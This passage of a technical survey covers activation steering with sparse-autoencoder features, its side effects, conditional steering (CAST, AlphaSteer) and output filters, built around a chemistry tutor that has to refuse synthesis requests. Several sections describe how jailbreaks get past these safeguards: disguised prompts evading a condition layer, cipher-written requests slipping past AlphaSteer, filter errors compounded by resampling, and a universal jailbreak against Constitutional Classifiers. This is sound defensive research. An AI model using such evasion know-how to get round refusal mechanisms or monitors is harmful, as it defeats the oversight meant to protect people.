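People usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most. These texts show what the feature responds to, which may differ from how it affects the output. Arad and colleagues measure the two separately. They first apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to $d_i$ and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores, $\ell$, as a description of the feature.

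The input score asks whether the feature responds to these same tokens. From up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, they collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of collected tokens, the score is the share that also appears in $\ell$:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}}=\frac{|T\cap\ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature with the large factor $s=10$. They find the best-ranked token from $\ell$ in the model's prediction and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$, with $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary:

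$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p,\qquad S_{\mathrm{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top. In practice, the score is roughly the probability of one of the feature's own words after steering.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with this feature did not visibly change how the model continued "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

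Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features at every layer of the two Gemma models. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed from about two thirds of the depth onwards, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that commonly accompany the intended one. Steering a feature for "contact", for example, filled the text with "lenses".

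One test of whether the output score predicts good steering counted how many of a feature's 20 words appeared in 20 generated tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Discarding features at random did not change the average. Features from later layers averaged about 0.8 without being selected by output score, so depth explains part of the gain.

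The test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success both look for the same 20 words. Both favour features that act like the token bias of a last-layer vector. A middle-layer feature that makes the tutor treat a request as restricted might cause a refusal through later layers, but the words it directly promotes would be names of chemicals rather than "Sorry", so it would get a low output score and the developer would discard it.

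### The dispute over AxBench

AxBench tests whether a method can bring a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. It has 500 concepts for each layer, each with an SAE feature. A language model gives every answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

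The table below shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction from labelled examples. The last three rows come from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE test and then kept only features above a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
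| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, SAE features steered worse than a difference of means at both layers. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples did not help, with scores of 0.186 and 0.143, which fits the distinction between input and output features. Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs are "not competitive" for steering or for detecting concepts.

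Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score improves steering two- to threefold. That is about right compared with the original SAE scores, but compared with their own rerun, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31. The rest of the difference comes from the rerun scoring higher than the original before any selection. They think this might be because they sampled new instructions or used a different model as the judge.

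Their selection also means the filtered averages include only concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the averages for the other methods include all 500. A developer who needs the tutor to refuse can't drop refusal from the list just because its feature scores badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply of May 2026 changes more of the procedure. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and chemistry, and used the users' tags as labels. They treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored each match between feature and tag with a version of the F1 score adjusted for how common the tag is. They dropped features with an output score below 0.001 and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

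They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping features and adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They chose a separate strength for each feature, between 100 and 575, whereas they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. For several forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA result. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better, so the "simple baselines" in their title do not include it.

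Easier concepts explain some of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with those from Neuronpedia. But they don't explain all of it, because feature steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for the presence of the concept alone, which it had not done with Neuronpedia's labels. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, even without the output score. The output score made only a modest difference in this experiment, which suggests that a reliable match between a feature and its label matters at least as much.

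The comparison with LoRA remains loose because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't compute a difference of means from the Stack Exchange labels. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that people tend to add supervision to a method whose appeal was that it needed none. Once a developer has labelled examples, the natural alternative is a steering vector computed directly from them, and the reply doesn't show that a feature would work better.

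The two papers largely test different things. AxBench measures how well the feature assigned to a given concept steers, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search a large set of features and tags for pairs that work. The tutor's developer wants one particular behaviour, which is closer to the AxBench setup, although better labels would help there too. Jørgensen and Hansen's positive result may also depend on the model or its SAEs, because they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public SAE collection Llama Scope.

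### Steering with groups of features

Steering a single feature may affect only part of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept among several features. *Methodological disaster zone* explains why a common training objective permits this. The penalty on feature activity depends only on total activity, so it can be the same whether the SAE represents a concept with one feature or several. Two equally good SAEs could therefore divide up refusal differently.

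Many methods therefore combine features. The decoder equation shows how such a combination relates to a difference of means. With bars for averages over the examples with the behaviour ($P$) and without it ($N$),

$$v=\bar h_P-\bar h_N=\sum_i(\bar z_{P,i}-\bar z_{N,i})\,d_i+(\bar e_P-\bar e_N)$$

The difference of means is thus a weighted sum of all features, plus a difference in reconstruction errors. A developer can filter this vector by keeping only some of the features. The tutor's developer could leave out a feature for chemical names and keep one for declining a request.

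Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined four methods that rank features by statistics, such as the difference in mean activation, and use the top $k$. Increasing $k$ improved steering at first, but the gains then stopped or reversed. With $k=100$, they kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

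Their own method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions, weighted in proportion to their similarity. It raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of method, task and model in their main experiment, on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Most gains were small, and the average was about 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in making Llama's text less toxic.

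More important for the tutor, all four methods beat an ordinary difference of means on five of the six combinations of task and model, even without the added neighbours. On the sixth, resolving knowledge conflicts in Gemma, the difference of means reached 60.3% and the four methods reached 58.5% to 59.8%. This is better evidence for SAEs than AxBench provides, perhaps because the methods use many features instead of one. But the text was usually slightly less fluent than with the difference of means, so the SAE vectors may have scored higher only because they steered more strongly.

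The selected features are also less transparent than one might expect from this method. For reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the second- and third-ranked features were labeled as relating to differing perspectives in relationships and to medical test results. Features for anger and vulgar language ranked fourth and fifth. A developer can't easily tell from such a list which features to remove, because either the labels or the rankings could be wrong.

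### Predicting side effects before steering

Decoder directions overlap because an SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions. Liu and colleagues found cosine similarities of up to 0.54 between selected features and their neighbours. At that similarity, adding a vector of length 10 along one direction also moves the activation by 5.4 along the other.

Duan tested whether such properties alone can predict a feature's side effects, without steering the model. The study covers 300 features in each of four models. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan added each feature's decoder direction after layer 12, with $\alpha=1$, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and recorded the changes in the logits and in the layer-16 SAE features.

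Stability measures whether a feature has a similar effect in different contexts. With $\Delta o_j$ for the change in the logits in context $j$, $\overline{\Delta o}$ for the average change and $n$ for the number of contexts, it is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta o_j,\overline{\Delta o})\big|$$

A version without the absolute value also penalises effects that reverse direction. Collateral spread is the number of features in a fixed set of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in the logits.

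The predictors include how crowded the neighbourhood of a feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature activates with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits through the unembedding alone. A regression on them ranked held-out features better than frequency or typical activation did. On Gemma, the weakest case, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.40 for the signed version of stability, 0.38 for the number of later features changed, and only 0.03 for the absolute version of stability. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not carry over to another.

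Duan then used the predictions to choose features to steer in new contexts. The table compares the features predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be messiest, in groups of 25 to 32.

| Model | Layers left after steering | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
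| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

In Gemma, the selection reduced collateral spread by about 4%, and stability was slightly worse, though not significantly. Because the groups also differed a little in the size of their effects, Duan treats even the 4% with caution. In Llama, the reduction was about a quarter. For the tutor, a screen like this might help choose between two refusal features that work equally well, but the steered model would still need to be tested.

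Stability differs more between models than between clean and messy features. It is high where few layers follow the intervention and low where many do, as expected from the earlier analysis of the Jacobian, because each additional layer can make the effect depend more on the context. The four models also have different sizes and kinds of SAE, so the table can't establish that depth is the cause. Still, in Gemma and Llama, where stability is about 0.2, adding one supposedly specific feature at a middle layer changed the next-token predictions quite differently from one passage to the next.

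These measurements are a limited guide to practical steering. A change in a later feature may be intended, since a refusal feature should change later features that help to produce the refusal. Duan also used a strength far from typical, adding one unit of the direction, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to at least 100 in a larger Gemma model. In GPT-2, the only model where Duan varied the strength, the advantage in collateral spread shrank when $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 2.

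### Whether features make steering more selective

Steering with a feature is not selective by itself, because adding $\alpha d_i$ shifts the activations by the same vector on every prompt, just as adding a difference of means does. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a "dinosaur" feature and asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model suggested dinosaur-themed names. The judge gave full marks for both the concept and following the instruction. Steering scores well on AxBench when the concept appears in every answer, but the tutor should refuse only some requests, so a high AxBench score is weak evidence of selectivity.

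No experiment described here compares the side effects of steering with SAE features and steering with a difference of means when both change the intended behaviour by the same amount. Duan cites a 2024 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which SAE steering improved a safety behaviour but damaged unrelated capabilities. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of controlled damage that makes the model less useful in production.

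The encoder offers a better route to selectivity, because it shows whether a feature is active. Suppose the developer finds a feature for giving synthesis instructions and clamps it to zero:

$$h'=h-z_i d_i$$

Wherever the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is 0 and the activation stays exactly the same, provided the developer adds the reconstruction error back. A school question therefore gets the same answer as before, as long as harmless chemistry doesn't activate the feature. The model may still give the instructions through related features or information in the error.

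The encoder's output can also determine when to steer. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, train a classifier on SAE activations to estimate the risk of a harmful answer. The system returns a fixed refusal if the risk is above a high threshold and does not intervene if it is below a low one. In between, it monitors each token and steers only while the risk is high. They also test every candidate direction by steering with it, because a direction can predict harm but have no effect when added.

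Their SAE is trained with an extra penalty that pushes each decoder direction to give similar weights to parts of the activation that tend to be active together. In Llama-3-8B, replacing a standard SAE with this one increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by 20.1 percentage points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The new SAE supplied both the steering directions and the activations that the classifier reads, so some of the gain may come from better decisions about when to steer.

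## The side effects of steering

A refusal vector that works can still make the chemistry tutor worse at chemistry, change its tone or make it refuse harmless questions, such as those about table salt. Most methods for choosing a layer ignore these effects because they rank layers only by how much steering changes the intended behaviour.

### Choosing the strength under a limit on capability loss

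In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj measured both the intended effect of steering and the loss of capability in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Each question offered two answers, and Raj recorded the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour.

Raj chose the layer first, without considering capability. After scanning all layers, Raj tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine neighbouring layers and kept the one with the largest combined effect in both directions. The table numbers layers from zero.

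| Model | Layers in the model | Best layers, all behaviours | Best layer for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 18 |

With the layer fixed, Raj measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. Write $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and LCB for the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient was acceptable if

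$$\min_k \mathrm{LCB}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big]\ge-\varepsilon$$

where the limit $\varepsilon$ was one, three or five percentage points. Raj took the acceptable coefficient that moved the behaviour furthest, or zero if none helped. The layer and coefficient then stayed frozen for a retest on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still clearly moved in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the limit. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations at each limit.

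| Limit on loss | Combinations with any steering | Passed the retest | Share of steered combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The intended effect held up on the retest, with an average shift in probability of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the selection data. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behaviour, but only nine kept the benchmarks within the limit.

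Some of these failures may be due to sampling noise. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 7% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss in accuracy is zero, but the confidence interval would typically extend more than a percentage point below zero, so the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that low pass rates at this limit may reflect such uncertainty.

Staying within the limit on three benchmarks did not protect other capabilities. At the three-point limit, accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K result is less certain because the test had only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss on their own. The rise in perplexity is better supported, partly because the losses on Wikipedia text closely followed relative strength, with a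 rank correlation of 0.82.

The refusal result is discouraging for the tutor. When the models wrote free answers to 24 prompts, a language model rated their refusal at 2.62 out of 4 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal. Steering away from refusal lowered the rating to 2.25 and made Llama 3.1 answer seven of the prompts without ever stopping. So a vector that makes a model prefer the refusing option in a two-way choice may not make it refuse more often in conversation.

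### Side effects on other behaviours

Capability tests don't show whether a refusal vector also makes the tutor curt or overconfident. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others. They used a list of 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, and three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a difference-of-means vector that reliably changed the behaviour it targeted.

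They steered each behaviour at five strengths, within a range that left the text coherent, and generated four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as the strength of steering behaviour $i$ increased. With $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ for its slope and $w_i$ for the width of the coherent range, the side effect is

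$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\cdot\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions shifted scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and initiative, or more terse. A refusal vector computed from short refusals and long answers could easily pick up this contrast.

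The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This limits a common safety check, which compares steering vectors by cosine similarity. The similarity of $v_i$ to $v_j$ equals that of $v_j$ to $v_i$, so it can't predict when the two vectors' effects on each other's behaviours have opposite signs. Raw similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best variant explained 23%. In Gemma-3-4B, similarity to the refusal vector correlated weakly with the measured effect on refusal (0.01 to 0.24 across three versions of the test). So even if a friendliness vector is nearly perpendicular to the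 refusal vector, a developer can't assume that it leaves refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered runs. From ordinary text, they fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering site, and a probe $r_j$ that reads behaviour $j$ there. The predicted effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes the result, so this forecast can be asymmetric. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

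The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. On the same kind of test, raw similarity got 66% to 75% of signs right, and the difference was not statistically distinguishable in any of the models. The forecast also missed 77% to 82% of the largest effects, which fell outside the tenth it flagged. A behaviour's general sensitivity to steering predicted the size of an effect better, but measuring that sensitivity requires steered runs.

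All these scores depend on the judging model. A second model's judgments largely matched the first's, but a human rater's rankings matched them closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

### Comparing layers at equal effect

Neither study shows which layer does the least damage. Raj fixed the layer before measuring capabilities and did not optimise layer and strength together, so a neighbouring layer might have shifted the behaviour almost as far with less damage to capabilities. Ong and colleagues steered each model at a single layer near the middle of its useful range.

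A fair comparison would hold the intended effect constant. If $E_l(\alpha)$ is the effect of steering at layer $l$ and $A_l(\alpha)$ is the model's accuracy, the developer would find the coefficient $\alpha_l$ that produces the same target effect $E^*$ at each layer and compare the losses:

$$E_l(\alpha_l)=E^*,\qquad C_l=A_l(0)-A_l(\alpha_l)$$

No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a similar measure, but compares versions of a model stored at different numerical precisions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports both the effect of steering and the quality of the text at two or three layers in each of four reasoning models. It uses largely the same coefficients at each layer, so both the steering effect and the damage to the text differ between layers.

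Billa's ratio of the intended effect to the change on unrelated prompts was higher at a late layer than at the middle one for arithmetic too (0.84 against 0.094). But the ratio also depends on the steering strength, $\alpha$. When steering is weak, the change in the target word's probability is proportional to $\alpha$, while the KL divergence, which measures the change on other prompts, is proportional to $\alpha^2$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore roughly doubles the ratio at the same layer.

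Raj's comparison at equal relative strength has a different problem. Unintended shifts were largest at 42% depth, which is also where three of the four models most often had their best layer. Vectors at that depth may have had larger effects of every kind, intended and unintended.

### Steering only when a condition is met

A developer can limit the side effects of steering by steering fewer prompts. In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee and colleagues use a condition vector $c$ to detect requests the model should refuse and a separate behaviour vector $v$ to make the model refuse them.

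To build a condition for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless instruction. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, centred these averages and took the direction along which the averages varied most. They computed $v$ similarly, but from the openings of responses, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". They then ran a search to choose the condition layer, a threshold $\theta$ and whether the condition is met when the score is above or below $\theta$.

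When a new prompt arrives, the system compares its activation $h$ at the condition layer with the projection of $h$ onto $c$. The cosine similarity between the two simplifies to

$$s=\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply a non-linear function to the projection. If $s$ is on the chosen side of $\theta$, the system adds $\alpha v$ at the steering layers in every later forward pass. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged, so a harmless question gets its normal answer. With this check, the small Qwen model that had refused to name two countries that use the euro once again tried to answer.

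In the earlier causal chain, CAST reads $R$ (recognition) and sets $D$ (refusal), so role-play would no longer help an attacker if the condition layer still detects the request. A disguise that prevents detection at that layer would still work. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented CAST, reports that the search for a condition layer covers only the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model. The check also runs only on the prompt, so it can't respond if the answer later turns harmful.

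CAST's condition often misfired in independent tests. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text in three small models, where the best conditions reached F1 scores of 70% to 73%. In Gemma 2 2B, the condition often failed to trigger, so the model kept its capabilities but also much of its toxicity. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions and worsened perplexity.

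Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, found that CAST raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 12.2% to 63.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts, but only from 32.0% to 46.0% on toxic user messages. Their own method replaces CAST's yes-or-no condition with a small network that predicts an overall steering strength for each prompt and a weight for each layer. It raised the refusal rate on the toxic messages to 93.0%. But the training objective contains only the overall strength, so the part of the network that outputs the layer weights is not trained directly, and the weights are weak evidence about which layers are best to steer.

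### Leaving harmless activations nearly unchanged

A condition that misfires gives a harmless question the full refusal vector. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid this sharp switch by computing the added vector from the activation itself. They multiply the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and add the result:

$$h'=h+\alpha\Delta h$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. First, they record activations at the last token of many harmless prompts and put them in the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The null space of $H_b$ consists of the directions perpendicular to all these activations. To find it, they compute the eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^\top$ and keep those with the smallest eigenvalues, as the columns of $\hat U$. The matrix

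$$P=\hat U\hat U^\top$$

then removes everything from an activation except its component in these directions. Next, they set $\Delta=\tilde\Delta P$ and fit $\tilde\Delta$ on harmful activations $H_m$ by regularised least squares:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\;\lVert\tilde\Delta PH_m-R\rVert+\beta\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert$$

Every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$, and $\beta$ limits overfitting.

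Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the second is always zero for school questions, as in $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$. $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, so a school question receives no steering. A restricted request at $(4,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$, which $\tilde\Delta$ maps to $r$. Because the map is linear, a request at $(4,1)$ receives $r/2$, and a well-disguised one at $(4,0.1)$ receives only $r/20$. The method therefore needs no threshold, but it steers a jailbreak less when the jailbreak's activations are closer to those of harmless requests.

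Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. As a result, harmless prompts are steered slightly. Treating more eigenvalues as zero should make harmful requests easier to recognise, but it should also disturb harmless ones more.

The test used seven kinds of jailbreak based on 100 harmful questions. The table gives three percentages: the average share of attacks that failed, the share of harmless questions answered on XSTest (a test for over-refusal), and accuracy on GSM8K.

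| Model | Steering | Attacks stopped | Harmless questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| | CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
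| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | CAST | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as the unconditional vector, while reducing the share of harmless questions answered by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. In Llama, however, it let through 37% of attacks with the request written in a cipher. The unconditional vector stopped all of these attacks, so the refusal vector was strong enough, but AlphaSteer seems not to have applied enough of it to these prompts.

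CAST's scores of zero on GSM8K should be read with some caution. Sheng and colleagues think its condition misclassified the math problems as harmful requests. But Llama solved 65% of them even with a refusal vector added to every prompt, so misclassification alone may not explain a score of zero. The researchers were also comparing CAST with their own method, and may have tuned CAST less carefully.

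AlphaSteer's main experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues don't know how well it works on reasoning models. The null space also covers only activations like those in the harmless sample. If that sample contained no chemistry, the tutor's ordinary questions could have a large component in the supposedly empty directions and be pushed strongly towards refusal. The developer would need to include many harmless chemistry questions in the sample, especially ones that mention dangerous substances.

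## Filtering the output

An output filter changes only which texts reach the user. It leaves the chemistry tutor's activations unchanged on every question, whereas AlphaSteer changes them slightly even on harmless ones. A short calculation shows how much the filter alters the tutor's behaviour, but how much harm it prevents depends on how well it recognises harmful text.

### Score, threshold and response

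*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that passes permitted text and substitutes something else for the rest. A real filter can only estimate whether a text is permitted. A classifier gives the text a score, usually an estimated probability of harm, and the system compares it with a threshold. Suppose the tutor's warning about mixing cleaning products scores 0.3 and a synthesis recipe scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the recipe, while a threshold of 0.2 blocks both.

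Cunningham and colleagues choose the threshold by how often the filter would refuse ordinary users. In most of their tests, they set it so that the filter refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

When a text exceeds the threshold, the system can block it and show a fixed message, replace it with another text, or discard it and have the model generate a new one (resampling).

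### Resampling until the filter accepts

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ to a given prompt, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of responses that the filter accepts. The probability that it accepts a single draw is

$$Z=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{A}}p(y)$$

Suppose the system draws independent responses until the filter accepts one. It delivers an accepted response $y$ if some number $n$ of draws fail and the next draw is $y$, so

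$$q(y)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-Z)^n\,p(y)=\frac{p(y)}{Z}\qquad\text{for } y\in\mathcal{A}$$

and $q(y)=0$ for all other responses. This is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. If one acceptable explanation was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A steering vector generally changes these ratios.

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the original one:

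$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{A}}q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{A}}q(y)\log\frac{1}{Z}=-\log Z$$

The number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/Z$. If the filter accepts 90% of responses ($Z=0.9$), the divergence is $-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the system needs 1.11 draws on average. On a school question with $Z=0.999$, the divergence is 0.001 nats. On a restricted request with $Z=0.01$, it is 4.6 nats and the system needs 100 draws on average, so the developer would have to limit the number of draws and have the system refuse when it reaches the limit.

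No other way of removing the rejected responses has a smaller divergence. For any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted responses,

$$D(r\,\|\,p)=D(r\,\|\,q)-\log Z$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $r=q$. So by this measure, a steering vector that removed exactly the same responses would change the tutor's answers at least as much as resampling does.

The calculation treats whatever the filter accepts as acceptable. If the filter makes mistakes, resampling gives a harmful answer more chances to get through. Suppose a jailbreak makes 99% of the tutor's responses harmful, and the filter accepts 2% of harmful responses and 99% of harmless ones. If the system blocks after one draw, a harmful answer gets through with probability $0.99\times0.02$, or about 2%. With unlimited resampling, this rises to

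$$\frac{0.99\times0.02}{0.99\times0.02+0.01\times0.99}\approx67\%$$

A limit of five draws gives about 9%. Resampling works better for occasional faults on ordinary prompts, where $Z$ is close to 1. For restricted chemicals, the tutor's developer has good reason to block instead.

### Checking a finished answer or a stream

A filter that checks only finished answers can evaluate the whole text before any of it reaches the user, but the user has to wait. Most chat systems instead show words as the model generates them, so the filter has to score an incomplete text repeatedly.

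The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues first evaluates the prompt alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model samples them. It caches its work on the prompt to avoid repeating it for every batch. A single flag blocks the rest of the response but can't retract what the user has already read. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

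Streaming also makes false alarms more likely, because the filter checks each answer many times. If each of 500 checks on a harmless answer had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the filter would block 4.9% of such answers. The real figure would be lower because scores on neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, but the developer still has to calibrate the threshold on whole conversations.

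Resampling works less well on a stream because the user has already seen the beginning. Suppose the tutor starts an answer with opening A or opening B with equal probability, and the filter accepts 90% of continuations after A but only 10% after B. Resampling whole answers gives $Z=0.5$, and 90% of the delivered answers start with A. If the system can resample only the continuation, half the delivered answers still start with B. The divergence is then $0.5(-\ln0.9)+0.5(-\ln0.1)\approx1.20$ nats, instead of the 0.69 nats from resampling whole answers.

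Training a streaming filter is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges might share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. With ordinary training, the classifier would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm if both continuations were equally common. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in their probes by first averaging the raw score $z_t$ over the last $M=16$ tokens, then weighting each position's error by that average:

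$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ set to 1, a position with an average score of 2 gets about 148 times the weight of one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and so a large penalty.

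Averaging prevents one unusual token from blocking an answer, but it delays the response to real harm. If the raw score jumped from −3 to 2, the 16-token average would become positive only at the tenth harmful token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

### The development of Constitutional Classifiers

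Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the classifiers' synthetic training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited content in ordinary language. The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues had one classifier for the prompt and another that scored the output without the prompt. It stopped most jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a domain.

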